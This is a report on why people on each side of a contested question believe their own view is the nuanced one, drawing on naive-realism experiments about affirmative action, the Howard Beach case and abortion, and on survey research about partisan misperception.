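# Why people on each side of a debate think their own position is the nuanced one

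## What is the belief that needs explaining?

People on both sides of a contested question often believe that their own position is more qualified and complex than the other side's, which they see as crude and driven by ideology. This report calls that belief the asymmetry. Research on it comes mainly from social psychology, where it grew out of work on how groups in conflict misjudge one another. Political science and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief, have also contributed. In this report, a partisan is anyone who takes a side on such a question, whether or not party politics is involved.

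A first example is affirmative action, meaning policies that give weight to race or sex in admissions and hiring to bring in groups that institutions have long kept out. Suppose a wealthy graduate offers a university about $20 million over ten years to pay for 100 students from disadvantaged minority groups. Helen would take the money. She thinks the university still misses talented people, though she worries that the places will go to the better-off families within each group, and she is not sure that race is a better measure of disadvantage than income. Marcus would turn the offer down. He too wants a more mixed student body and would gladly pay for recruiters in poor school districts, but he thinks it unfair to set places aside by race and is unsure whether a temporary scheme would be tolerable. Yet Helen would say that Marcus is defending privilege and calling it fairness, and Marcus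 thinks Helen is repeating what liberals are supposed to believe.

Helen and Marcus are invented, but the offer comes from experiments that Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) ran with students at Stanford and Princeton, reported in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*. The dispute over affirmative action is much like Helen and Marcus's. Many people back its goals but resist some specific policies, so the wording of a survey question can put the same person in either camp. Supporters nonetheless tend to regard opponents as reactionaries who want to limit minority access to education, and opponents tend to regard supporters as liberals who would give up standards and fairness. Sherman and colleagues argue that partisans fail to appreciate that people on the other side have mixed feelings as well.

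### Where the idea comes from

*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) proposed the modern form of the hypothesis, that people believe others see the world in black and white "while they alone appreciate fully the subtler grays". On this account, Helen thinks she is more careful than Marcus, but she also suspects, to a lesser extent, that her fellow supporters are ideologues. Robinson's group did find partisans describing their own side in that way. The asymmetry people see between the two camps may therefore be part of a wider one they see between themselves and nearly everybody else.

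A construal is the way a person interprets a fact or event before judging it. A familiar worry is that people in a dispute don't notice how much their construals differ, and so can't understand how a sane opponent reached the opposite verdict. Robinson and colleagues thought a subtler mistake was likely in long-running public arguments. After years of hearing about abortion or race in the news, both sides know that they interpret the facts differently, but they are mistaken about why. Helen, for example, thinks that she based her view on the evidence, while her opponent Marcus interpreted the evidence to fit a view he already held. That belief gives her reason to expect his interpretation of any new fact to match his politics, so she will tend to expect more disagreement than there is. *Extremism, Power, and the Imagined Basis of Social Conflict* applies the same reasoning to other disputes,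 including those over criminal justice, government budget cuts and which books belong in the Western canon.

Part of this belief was described much earlier. Gustav Ichheiser, a social psychologist, wrote in 1949 that when other people see the world differently, we put it down to "some basic intellectual and moral defect" in them, which implies that we see things as they are. Ross, Lepper and Ward (2010), in *History of Social Psychology*, cite Benjamin Franklin's remark in 1787 that most men "think themselves in possession of all truth" and put any difference from them down to error. Neither passage is about complexity. Robinson's group added that people also think the opponent's view is *simple*. This is a separate belief, because someone can think an opponent badly mistaken and also think the mistake elaborate, which is how many conspiracy theories look to people who don't believe them.

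The other source of the idea is Solomon Asch, who in papers of 1940 and 1948 distinguished the "judgment of the object" from the "object of judgment". Two people may judge the same thing differently, or they may use one name for two things and judge each of them sensibly. Affirmative action is easily confused in the second way. Sherman's group note that definitions vary widely even in the writings of social scientists, and that even some of the people who carry out the policies misunderstand them, so they asked students about one specified plan rather than affirmative action in general.

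Asch's distinction helps explain why one side can seem simple to the other. If Marcus has fixed quotas in mind while Helen is thinking of outreach and a second look at borderline applicants, his flat "no" may be a considered answer about quotas. Helen hears it as a "no" to outreach, which sounds doctrinaire. His reasoning can look crude to her even if it isn't, because she is applying it to a policy he wasn't judging.

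### Four claims in one

"My view is nuanced and theirs is simple" runs together at least four claims about the opponents:

- They are more extreme: on the question at issue, their answer lies further from the middle.
- They are more uniform: from their answer on one issue, an observer could predict their answers on the others. Psychologists speak here of ideological consistency, the degree to which a person's views on different issues all fall on the same side.
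- They have fewer doubts. A person with doubts shows ambivalence, which means accepting considerations on both sides of a question, with or without reaching an overall verdict.
- They got their view from ideology, whereas I got mine from the evidence.

A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Marcus might want every racial preference in the country abolished, which is an extreme position by most standards, and still grant that a long history of exclusion is a strong reason to keep them. Helen would then be right that he is extreme and wrong that he has no doubts. How someone came to a view also doesn't determine how many doubts they have about it. Someone can inherit a political view from their parents along with all the parents' qualifications, and someone else can read the research for a year and end up with fewer doubts than they started with.

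Extremity and uniformity are the easiest pair to confuse, and one of the affirmative action experiments shows the difference. Sherman's group asked 53 Stanford undergraduates what the university should do about the graduate's offer and what they thought about abortion and immigration, all on scales from 1 to 9. The students also guessed the average views of those who supported or rejected the plan. They expected rejecters to be about 3 points more pro-life than supporters, but rejecters were about 1 point more *pro-choice*, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They correctly expected rejecters to favor tighter immigration rules, but guessed a gap of 4.6 points when it was about 1.7. A supporter who assumed that a student who rejected the plan was conservative on everything would therefore have been right about his position on the plan, wrong about abortion, and partly right about immigration.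 Only 11 of the students rejected the plan, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the example is only meant to show that this kind of mistake is possible.

When a student guesses that "people who reject the plan" are very conservative, the student may be overestimating how closely views on the plan are tied to general ideology, or may simply be picturing someone at the extreme end of the scale who furiously rejects it. To separate these possibilities, Sherman's group ran a later experiment in which everybody had to choose between adopting and rejecting the plan, with no degrees in between. Students still expected adopters and rejecters to differ by about 4 points on a scale from liberal to conservative, while the groups' own ratings differed by 1.4. A mistaken picture of extreme answers on the plan is much less likely to explain that result.

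The four claims are separate, but people often hold them together, partly because each seems to support the next. Once Helen has decided that ideology explains Marcus's answer on admissions, she has a reason to expect it to determine his answers on other issues too, and to make him firm about them. Her own case seems to her to be the opposite. She is aware of her reservations about the plan and takes them as a sign that she reached her view by weighing facts, since she assumes an ideologue would have none. Both inferences can be wrong. People with a strong ideology can be torn, particularly when two of its principles conflict, and a person with many reservations may have reached a verdict before any of them came up.

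The claims also need to be kept apart because they may have different explanations. Robinson's group concede that ordinary theories of stereotyping, on which people exaggerate what the members of a group have in common, could predict that partisans will think their opponents too extreme and too uniform. They argue that such theories less easily explain why people think others' views come from a different kind of source than their own, or why partisans apply the same unflattering picture to their allies. Evidence that people overestimate how extreme others are is therefore not enough to establish the whole asymmetry, because it leaves open whether they also think their opponents have fewer doubts than they do.

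### Why the two comparisons conflict

Both sides can hold qualified views, but the two views can't each be more qualified than the other in the same respect. Suppose we count the opposing considerations that each person accepts as having real weight. Helen believes her count is higher than Marcus's, and Marcus believes his is higher than hers. Both counts can be high, but at least one of these beliefs is false, and if the counts are equal, both are.

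This argument does not show which of them is wrong. Helen may really be the more careful of the two, and Marcus thinking the same of himself does not refute her. But feeling more careful is not enough to settle the matter, because at least one of them has that feeling and is wrong.

The phrase "in the same respect" matters because Helen and Marcus may both be correct if she means that she has thought harder about how admissions work in practice and he means that he has thought harder about what fairness requires. They would then be using "nuance" for different things and would not disagree about who is more careful.

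There is a second way out. Partisans seldom compare themselves with one particular opponent. They compare themselves with the typical one, and Helen can be more thoughtful than the typical opponent of affirmative action while Marcus is more thoughtful than the typical supporter. Two unusually reflective people could both be right in this way. Whole camps cannot. Suppose that every supporter and every opponent believes that their own score is higher than the other camp's median, the score of the person in the middle when the members line up in order. Take whichever camp has the lower median, or either camp if the medians are equal. At least half of its members score no higher than their own median, which is itself no higher than the other camp's. All of those people are wrong. If the belief were universal, then, at least half of one side would be mistaken, however thoughtful the exceptions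 were. (With averages in place of medians the guarantee is much weaker, because a few very low scores can drag an average below nearly everyone in the group.)

The two sides' claims about sources conflict more directly, because each claim is about both sides. Helen thinks that evidence led her to her view and ideology led Marcus to his, while Marcus thinks the reverse. They cannot both be right, and both are wrong if they arrived at their views by much the same mixture of evidence and prior commitment.

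So some of the people who hold this belief are wrong, and their error needs a cause. One candidate is naive realism, which *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) defines as the conviction that one sees the world as it is, so that others will see it differently only if something other than reality is shaping their response. Another is motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants to reach, such as that they are rational and fair, shapes how they reason. Naive realism could produce the asymmetry even in a person with no wish to feel superior, whereas motivated reasoning depends on such a wish and should produce less of the asymmetry in people who do not mind how the comparison turns out.

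## Do people on both sides rate their own views as more complex?

People on both sides tend to rate their own views as more complex than a typical opponent's, at least in the United States, where nearly all the research comes from. The difference is small when researchers ask about complexity directly. Most of the older evidence is about whether people see their opponents as more extreme, more uniform and more ideological. In much of it, people contrast themselves with their allies as well as their opponents.

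### Liberals and conservatives on one killing

In 1986 a group of white people chased Michael Griffith, a young Black man, in Howard Beach, a neighborhood of New York, and a passing car struck and killed him as he fled. A court convicted some of the pursuers, but many details remained in dispute. Robinson and colleagues gave a one-page account of the case to 59 Stanford undergraduates: 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 "neutrals" who had placed themselves at the exact middle of a political scale. The students then rated how true they thought statements from press reports were. Some statements reflected badly on the pursuers (that they had deliberately chased Griffith into traffic) and others on Griffith (that he had taken cocaine that night). The researchers used twelve of these ratings to compute a score for each student, from 0 for the interpretation most hostile to Griffith to 100 for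 the one most hostile to his pursuers.

Liberals averaged 63 and conservatives 54, a gap of 9 points. When the students guessed how the liberals and conservatives in the study would answer, liberals and conservatives each assumed a gap of about 36 points, and the neutrals assumed 41. Psychologists call this false polarization, which means overestimating how far apart two sides are, or how extreme and uniform each is. Most of the error was about conservatives. All three groups, including conservatives, guessed a conservative average between 32 and 37, but none of the 20 conservatives scored that low.

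These guesses show what students believed about the two camps' interpretations, but not where they thought the interpretations came from. So the researchers also asked, on a seven-point scale, how much political ideology had influenced each student's own judgments of the case and how much it had influenced each camp's. They had put a similar question about "general political orientation" to 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups in 1989, in a study of the abortion debate. The average ratings were:

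| Who gave the rating | Influence on oneself | Influence on one's own side | Influence on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals (Howard Beach) | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Conservatives (Howard Beach) | 3.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Pro-choice (abortion) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Pro-life (abortion) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The numbers rise from left to right in every row, so all four groups thought politics had influenced their opponents more than themselves. But in every row, most of the rise is between people's ratings of themselves and their ratings of their own side. The conservatives in the Howard Beach study rated liberals 2.0 points higher than themselves and other conservatives 1.7 points higher. Liberals rated conservatives 1.3 points higher than themselves and other liberals 0.9 points higher. The groups therefore mostly thought that politics had influenced other people more than themselves, and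 they thought it had influenced opponents somewhat more than their own side.

The neutrals, who belonged to neither camp, exaggerated the gap at least as much as the partisans did. They rated ideology's influence on liberals at 5.5 and on conservatives at 5.6. Robinson's group conclude that the mistake comes from ideas everyone shares about what taking sides does to people, rather than from taking sides oneself. That seems right about the size of the gap, but the neutrals may have had something at stake too, since a person in the middle may enjoy thinking that people with strong opinions are ideologues. Still, dislike of the other side can't be the whole explanation if people without a side make the same error.

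The students' ratings of evidence were less consistent than their ratings of ideology. In the Howard Beach study, liberals and conservatives rated the influence of the available evidence on themselves at 4.7 and 5.2, and on each other at 3.7 and 3.9, as the hypothesis predicts. The results of the abortion study were mixed. Pro-choice participants thought that the likely consequences of restrictive laws had barely influenced their opponents (2.3), while pro-life participants rated that influence on themselves at 3.6. But pro-life participants thought that knowledge of actual cases had influenced pro-choice people (5.5) much more than it had influenced them (3.4), the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

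Both sides also named "general philosophical beliefs" as the strongest influence on their own view of abortion, and they rated its influence on everyone else about as high. So they didn't claim to have reached their views from facts alone, but they resisted the word "political". Robinson and colleagues interpret the results similarly, noting that people would admit to influences of this kind but preferred to call them philosophical, religious or ethical. The asymmetry may thus depend on the label. Helen may call her own influences principles and Marcus's influences politics, even if she means much the same thing by both words.

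People also didn't exaggerate every difference. Among 88 students in a psychology class, 57% of the pro-life students and 12% of the pro-choice students thought most unwanted babies would find adoptive parents if the courts restricted abortion. That gap of 45 percentage points was larger than the two sides had guessed (35 and 43). But the two sides did overestimate how much they differed in sympathy for six women, described in the abortion study, who had chosen to end a pregnancy. Pro-life participants felt more sympathy for the women than both sides had guessed, and pro-choice participants felt less.

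### From one answer to a whole outlook

In their affirmative action experiments, Sherman and colleagues tested how much people infer about someone from a single policy answer. Students said whether the university should take the wealthy graduate's offer, then guessed the general political views of the plan's supporters and rejecters. Of the 78 Stanford undergraduates in the first experiment, 58 supported the plan and 14 rejected it. The second experiment also covered abortion and immigration. The table gives the actual and expected gaps between supporters and rejecters on nine-point scales. A positive number means rejecters were, or students expected them to be, more conservative than supporters.

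| Topic | Real gap | Gap supporters assumed | Gap rejecters assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ideology, first experiment | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| General ideology, second experiment | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Abortion | −1.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Immigration | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Supporters and rejecters made nearly the same mistake, and the few neutral students made it too. How strongly a student supported the plan did not predict how large a gap they assumed, and neither did how extreme their answer was, although samples this small could easily miss a modest relationship.

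As in the Howard Beach study, people misjudged their own side. Rejecters in the first experiment placed themselves at 4.2 on the ideology scale, slightly to the liberal side of its midpoint, but guessed that rejecters in general would average 6.9. A typical rejecter apparently thought he was a fairly liberal person who had a problem with this particular plan and that the other rejecters were conservatives who opposed it on principle, when most of them were in the same position as he was. Supporters also misjudged their own side, but by less. They placed themselves at 3.6 and supporters in general at 2.9.

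Students misjudged rejecters by 2.6 points on average and supporters by 1.1. Sherman's group point out that earlier research also found majorities exaggerating the views of minorities more than the reverse. Conservatives were the most misjudged group in the Howard Beach study too, but Stanford was a predominantly liberal campus. So we can't tell from these experiments whether people misjudge conservatives in particular or whichever side is locally outnumbered.

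Some people are quicker than others to infer a person's whole outlook from a few of their views. PsyPost's *Recognizing political belief patterns fuels deeper animosity among voters* describes an experiment in which a researcher named Cely showed people profiles that revealed only some of a person's political views. Consistent liberals and conservatives who recognized an opposing pattern expected to disagree on the hidden issues too, while people without a structured ideology did not make that assumption. Politically sophisticated participants expected the most disagreement because they knew best which views usually go together. If that holds generally, students at a selective university may be more prone to this error than the average citizen.

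The contrast with one's own side may also be weaker outside universities. For *How Republicans and Democrats See Their Own Ideology and Their Party's*, Pew Research Center asked 5,103 American adults in April 2026 to place themselves and their party on an eleven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. The two ratings were similar on average. Only about a quarter of partisans put themselves at exactly the same point as their party. Many of the others saw themselves as somewhat more moderate than the party, and many as more ideologically distinct. Pew asked about position rather than the influence of ideology, and about a party rather than the people in it, so the results don't contradict the student studies. But they do suggest that people don't uniformly see themselves as more moderate than the rest of their side.

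### Asking about complexity itself

A student could believe everything in the two tables above without thinking opponents' views are less complex in any other sense. Spohn, Dorison and Minson measured this belief more directly in *Beyond Extremity*, a 2024 research poster. They define ideological complexity as how varied and nuanced a person's political views are across issues, or across policies within one issue. Each of their studies used a different measure to compare people's own views with those of a typical member of the opposing party.

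In one study, 275 people rated their own position on eight policies, each on a 100-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and then the position of a typical member of the other party. The researchers measured complexity as the variance of the eight answers, or how widely they spread. Someone who is firmly liberal on all eight policies has a variance near zero, while someone who is liberal on five and conservative on three has a large one. People's own answers varied more than the answers they gave for the other party's member, by 0.60 standard deviations (*d* = 0.60, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how extreme people thought that member was, so imagining an extremist doesn't fully explain it.

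In another study, a nationally representative sample of 1,310 people directly rated the complexity of their own policy views and a typical opponent's, on scales from "not at all complex" to "very complex". They rated their own as more complex, but only by *d* = 0.23. If ratings follow a bell curve, this would put the average rating people gave themselves above about 59% of the ratings they gave opponents, where 50% would mean no difference. Many people must have rated a typical opponent's views as at least as complex as their own.

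In the remaining comparison, 527 people reported how many of eight policy statements they agreed with and guessed the number for a typical member of each party. They thought opponents were less complex than themselves (*d* = 0.37) and less complex than typical members of their own party (*d* = 0.24), whom they also thought less complex than themselves. As in the older experiments, people saw a difference between themselves and everyone else, and a further difference between their own side and the other.

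Spohn and colleagues registered their plans before running the studies, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards, and their samples are much larger than the student samples. However, their poster omits the exact policies and the wording of most questions, among other details. The differences in effect size also need explaining. The variance measure may have given the largest effect partly because it can produce an apparent asymmetry even among people who know their opponents' views perfectly.

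### The typical member who doesn't exist

In a hypothetical party of four, Ana departs from the party line on taxes, Ben on guns, Carla on immigration and Dan on schools, and each follows it on the other three issues. Three of the four members follow the line on each issue, so it correctly describes what the typical member thinks about that issue. But combining the four correct descriptions produces a person who never dissents, although every member of the party does.

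Suppose Helen belongs to another party with the same structure but dissents from it on one issue. If she compares herself with the typical member of Ana's party, issue by issue, she will conclude that her views are more mixed than her opponents'. Ana will conclude the same when she compares herself with Helen's party. Both are right about how opinion in the other party divides on each issue, but they are wrong to treat the four answers as a description of one person.

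Averages have the same effect. Suppose the party line on each issue is 90 on a 100-point scale and a dissenting position is 10. On every issue, three members are at 90 and one is at 10, so the average is (90 + 90 + 90 + 10) / 4 = 70. The "typical member" therefore holds four positions of 70, with a variance of zero. Each real member holds three positions at 90 and one at 10, which also average 70 but have a variance of (20² + 20² + 20² + 60²) / 4 = 1,200, or a standard deviation of about 35 points. Adjusting for the average position would not remove this difference, because the imaginary member and the real ones have the same average.

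The study that used variance is exposed to this problem because it compared the spread of each person's own answers with the spread of the answers they guessed a typical opponent would give. The *d* of 0.60 probably overstates how much simpler people think real opponents are. Nobody knows by how much, since people asked about a typical opponent may well picture someone they know, inconsistencies included, instead of estimating an average for each policy. There is some reason to think that people don't allow enough for differences among opponents. Dias, Lelkes and a colleague found that members of both parties underestimate how varied opinion is in their own party as well as in the other, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity of Each Other's Views*.

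This problem doesn't affect most of the earlier results. In the Howard Beach study, the researchers compared a guessed average with a real average on a single score, so the two were directly comparable. The same is true of the gaps in the affirmative action experiments. Ratings of how much ideology influences people are unaffected for a similar reason. If everyone in a camp gave themselves a 4, 4 would be the right answer for the camp's average member. The problem arises only when someone combines separate answers about an average person into a pattern across issues.

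Asking for a count also helps. Every member of Ana's party follows the line on three issues out of four, so an observer who guesses "three" for the typical member is right, even if she can't say which three. The study with 527 people asked for counts. It also allowed a comparison between a typical opponent and a typical ally, which is the best protected result because both are imaginary composites. If people overlook individual dissent when they think about a typical member, they should do so for both sides. One party's dissenters might be more scattered across the issues than the other's, which would make that party look more uniform than it is. But this would widen the gap for outsiders and narrow it for the party's own members, so the two effects would roughly cancel in a balanced sample.

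The *d* of 0.24 is therefore the better guide to how much simpler people think the other camp is than their own. This comparison is still imperfect because most people know more allies than opponents. When asked about a typical ally, they may think of a friend with some awkward opinions, but they may have only the composite to go on for a typical opponent.

Some people may also take "typical" to mean the purest example of a group rather than its average member. Robinson and colleagues worried about this in the abortion study, so in the Howard Beach study they asked students to guess the average answer of everyone who had chosen one of the two points at either end of the political scale. Students still exaggerated. It also seems unlikely that they were picturing only the most extreme members, because the nine liberals at the very end of the scale judged the case almost exactly as the other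 liberals did.

### Feeling more correct and less arrogant

Thinking that one's view is more complex than other people's is different from thinking that it is more correct, though the two presumably often go together. Researchers study the second belief separately, under the name "belief superiority". In *Feeling Superior Is a Bipartisan Issue*, Toner, Leary and colleagues (2013) measured it in 527 Americans on nine contentious issues. For each issue, people rated their own view on a scale from "no more correct than other viewpoints" to "totally correct", meaning the only correct view. People at either extreme of an issue felt more superior about their views than people in between.

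According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On the Political Fringes, Feelings of Superiority Abound*, conservatives felt most superior about their views on voter identification laws, taxes and affirmative action, and liberals about theirs on aid to the needy, torture and the role of religion in policymaking. Harris and Van Bavel (2021), in *Preregistered Replication of "Feeling superior is a bipartisan issue"*, repeated the research in May 2020 with 1,319 people. Belief superiority rose toward both political extremes, and neither the left nor the right scored higher overall. Almost half the participants failed the attention checks, but the main result was the same with and without them. The average was moderate, at 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 5.

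Belief superiority and false polarization are probably not the same thing. Belief superiority is strongest at the extremes, but neutral students exaggerated the distance between liberals and conservatives as much as anyone, and the extremity of people's views made no detectable difference in the affirmative action experiments. So a person in the middle may have a crude picture of both camps without being especially sure of her own opinion. Neither study of belief superiority measured how complex people thought their views were. Someone who says her position on torture is the only correct one may think it is subtle, or may think the matter is simple.

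The belief that opponents lack intellectual humility, the readiness to recognize that one's beliefs might be wrong, is more closely related to the asymmetry. In *Partisanship, Humility, and Epistemic Polarization*, Nadelhoffer, Graves and colleagues asked 318 Democrats and Republicans how well statements such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence" described them and typical members of the other party. They also asked how arrogant, open-minded and irrational those typical members were. The analysis covers correlations between answers rather than the average gap between how people rated themselves and their opponents, so it is better evidence about who thinks badly of opponents than about how many people do.

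Participants who valued humility more rated their opponents worse on it and on related qualities (a correlation of 0.32 with negative ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who granted that their own political views might be wrong rated opponents somewhat better (a correlation of −0.27 with the same negative ratings). Nadelhoffer and colleagues suggest that people who prize humility are harder on those who seem to lack it, much as people who prize tolerance seldom tolerate intolerance. If Helen cares a great deal about careful thinking, that may be part of why she is so quick to find Marcus careless. These correlations are modest, and they can't show which attitude leads to the other.

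Pew Research Center's *As Partisan Hostility Grows, Signs of Frustration With the Two-Party System* (2022), a survey of 6,174 American adults, shows how common the unflattering picture of the other side is. Among Democrats, 83% said that Republicans were more closed-minded than other Americans, and 69% of Republicans said the same about Democrats. Yet about four in ten in each party also said that "too extreme" described their own party at least somewhat well.

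Such answers reflect dislike as well as judgments about how opponents think, since people who dislike a group will agree with many bad statements about it. In the same survey, 72% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than other Americans, slightly more than the share who called them closed-minded. But complaints about thinking seem to be distinct from complaints about character. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* compared the two directly and reported that both Democrats and Republicans rated the other party as more unintelligent than immoral, and that ratings on these two traits formed separate groups.

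### How far the findings reach

The most detailed experiments, Robinson's and Sherman's, have the narrowest samples. Their participants were students, most of them at Stanford, and some of the groups were very small. Student partisans may also be more moderate than partisans elsewhere. If so, the assumed gaps might be less exaggerated for the wider public. The poster and the Pew surveys found the general pattern beyond campuses too, but they tested fewer parts of it.

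Nearly all the participants were American, and the larger studies mostly asked about Democrats and Republicans. Where two parties dominate, "the other side" is easy to identify, and the parties combine positions on many unrelated issues. Voters choosing among six parties might have a less uniform picture of their opponents, or several uniform pictures. Sherman and colleagues mention unpublished data that suggest similar exaggeration between Israeli hawks and doves and between people from former East and West Germany, but that is weak evidence for a claim about people in general.

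The evidence also relies on self-report. Conservatives in the Howard Beach study rated ideology's influence at 3.7 on themselves and 5.4 on other conservatives. Both averages can't be right, because they describe the same group, but we can't tell from the ratings which one was wrong. Perhaps ideology influenced most of them at about 5.4, and they judged their allies correctly but underestimated its influence on themselves. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable or unwilling to report their own views accurately, although they saw no sign of a systematic bias in their data. Which rating was wrong matters for explaining the asymmetry. If people judge others correctly but miss the same influence in themselves, we need to explain why their own views seem to them to have come from the facts, and better information about their opponents wouldn't correct the mistake.

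## Why does one's own view seem to come from the facts?

People seldom notice themselves interpreting things. When Helen reads about the graduate's offer, it looks to her like a good offer with some risks attached, much as a wall looks yellow. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward, psychologists who developed the theory of naive realism in the 1990s, thought this ordinary experience explains a good deal of what people believe about their opponents. In a 1996 chapter, *Naive Realism in Everyday Life*, they divided the theory into three assumptions, or tenets:

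- I see things as they are, and my opinions come from looking at the facts without bias.
- Other people will agree with me if they have the same facts and think about them reasonably.
- People who still disagree must lack the facts, reason badly or lazily, or have a bias such as ideology or self-interest.

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue that people rely on the first tenet in everyday life, even though few would defend it in a philosophy class. Someone who has learned that color depends on the human eye still treats a wall as really yellow, and thinks an animal that sees it differently has an altered view of the real wall. People are just as confident about political questions, which leave much more room for interpretation.

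An early experiment illustrates the other two tenets. In 1977 Ross and his colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Both those who agreed and those who refused thought most students would choose as they had, and that the opposite choice revealed more about a student's personality. If you find the request harmless, only a refusal seems to need explaining, and the obvious explanation is something about the person who refused.

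### From disagreement to a simple opponent

Helen can reason about Marcus in the same way. To her, the facts plainly show that the university should take the money, so she assumes that something about him makes him disagree. Her kindest explanation is that he hasn't heard something she knows, perhaps how few students from poor districts apply, and she tells him.

Ross and Ward concluded in 1995 that naive realists expect open-minded discussion to narrow a disagreement quickly, but that this confidence is usually short-lived, according to the introduction to You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of an interview with Ross. If Marcus hears Helen out and still says no, she can't easily attribute his answer to missing information. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross says people then conclude that an opponent who has heard the truth and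 still disagrees must be biased. If Ross is right, failing to persuade opponents with the facts can leave us thinking worse of them than before.

Marcus might instead be a careless thinker, but in politics it is always easy to accuse someone of bias. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross mention self-interest, peer pressure and media brainwashing among the explanations that partisans can cite. At least one of these will seem to fit almost anybody.

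Helen can think Marcus is biased without thinking his views are simple. To conclude that they are simple, she also has to expect the same bias to determine his answers on immigration and abortion, as Sherman and colleagues think people do.

This step depends on which explanation Helen has chosen. If Marcus only lacked information about admissions, she could infer nothing about his view of abortion. If he reasoned badly in general, he should err in no consistent direction, which would make him harder to predict. Self-interest would make him predictable only where he had something to gain or lose. Of the explanations Ross and Ward list, only ideology would make him predictable on nearly every issue, and only if it gives a clear answer to each question. A belief in fairness, for instance, could be a reason to support or oppose the graduate's plan.

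### Clear and complicated at once

The theory seems to contradict itself, because someone who thinks the truth is plain to see ought to think it simple, but the asymmetry is the belief that one's own view is the *complicated* one. We might expect a naive realist to claim common sense and accuse the other side of making excuses and needless distinctions, and people do sometimes argue like that.

Robinson and colleagues avoid the contradiction by proposing that people believe reality itself is ambiguous, and even inconsistent in places, and that they are the ones who see it accurately. Helen thinks she sees the admissions question as it is, with all its complications, so she concludes that anyone who finds it straightforward can't be looking at it properly.

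As Sherman and colleagues suggest, Helen's mixed feelings then reassure her that she started from the facts. The researchers also think that people sometimes admit that their experiences, as victims of racism or of affirmative action, have shaped their politics, but regard their own experiences as a source of insight and their opponents' as a source of distortion. So Helen could say that being passed over for a job changed her mind about preferences, and still believe that it only helped her see the facts.

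If the question is complicated, reasonable people could still weigh its parts differently and reach different verdicts, but the second tenet leads people to expect agreement. To hold both beliefs, Helen has to think that the considerations add up to one answer for anybody who takes them all in. That is coherent, since a doctor may find a case complicated and still expect every competent colleague to make the same diagnosis. But it is a stronger belief than the belief that the question is complicated. If Helen gave it up, she could still see all the same complexity without thinking less of Marcus for his answer.

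Neither Robinson's group nor Sherman's tested whether doubts make people feel more objective. A researcher could test this by reminding some people of their doubts about a policy and then asking everyone how much the evidence had shaped their view. If people treat their doubts as proof of their objectivity, those who got the reminder should give higher ratings.

### Half the arguments, just as sure

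A view can also seem to come from the facts because the person who holds it doesn't notice that some facts are missing. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) gives the example of a driver who honks at a car that seems to be waiting too long at a stop sign, then sees a mother pushing a stroller across the road in front of it. Both drivers would interpret the stroller the same way, as a reason to stop, but the one who honked assumed he could already see enough to judge.

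To test this assumption, researchers gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate, and one neutral point. Another 503 read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate. Nobody told these two groups that anything was missing.

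People who had read only one side's arguments rated their information as no less adequate than the control group did. They also felt about as able to make a competent recommendation, with the two groups averaging 0.81 and 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for the control group. But the arguments they read greatly affected what they recommended. About 88% of those who had read only the case for merging chose it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who had read only the case against it. The one-sided readers were also somewhat more confident in their recommendations, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for the control group.

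Most people also expected others to agree with them. Control participants guessed on average that 62% of people would make the same choice as they had. The group split 55 to 45, so accurate guesses would have averaged about 50%. Those who had read only the case for merging guessed 68%, and those who had read only the case against guessed 65%. Both guesses were too high if participants had in mind people who knew all the arguments. If they had in mind people who had read the same article, accurate guesses would have averaged about 79% among readers of the case for merging and about 65% among readers of the case against. In that case, the first group guessed too low and the second was about right.

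Half the people in each one-sided group also read the missing arguments before answering any questions about how well informed they were. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to stick to their first recommendation, and about two-thirds did (64% of those who first read the case for merging and 68% of the others). But enough switched to make the overall recommendations similar to the control group's. If nearly all the switchers moved toward the arguments they had just read, support for merging would have fallen from 88% to about 52% in one group and risen from 23% to about 55% in the other. Average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

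Sharing the information removed most of the disagreement that came from reading different articles, as naive realists would predict. But the control group still divided almost evenly, even though its members had all the information from the start and presumably no great ideological stake in a fictional school's water supply. Helen's explanations for disagreement leave out the possibility that people with the same facts and no such stake can reach opposite conclusions.

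New information may not bring the sides together in real disputes. Gehlbach's group note that it failed to do so in earlier research on capital punishment, a subject on which many people have firm opinions. Their measure of adequacy is also broad. It combines ratings of whether there was enough information with ratings of how relevant, believable, important and trustworthy the information was, so a one-sided article could score well partly because it was believable. But the breadth of the scale probably isn't the whole explanation, because a separate question about whether people understood enough of the key details also gave similar results across the groups.

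Participants thought they knew enough to decide, but they didn't think they knew everything. All the groups said they still had some questions, and people who had read a single article were fairly curious to read another (70 out of 100). Thinking they knew enough was a smaller mistake than thinking they had the whole story, and it is hard to avoid when nothing in the article shows what is missing.

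### Assuming that opponents know the same news

Missing information is the most charitable of the three explanations for an opponent's view, but people may pass over it too quickly. One possible reason is the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside what we know when we imagine someone who doesn't know it. Economists named it in 1989, after an experiment in which people lost money by trading as though others in the market shared their private information, even though they knew the others didn't have it.

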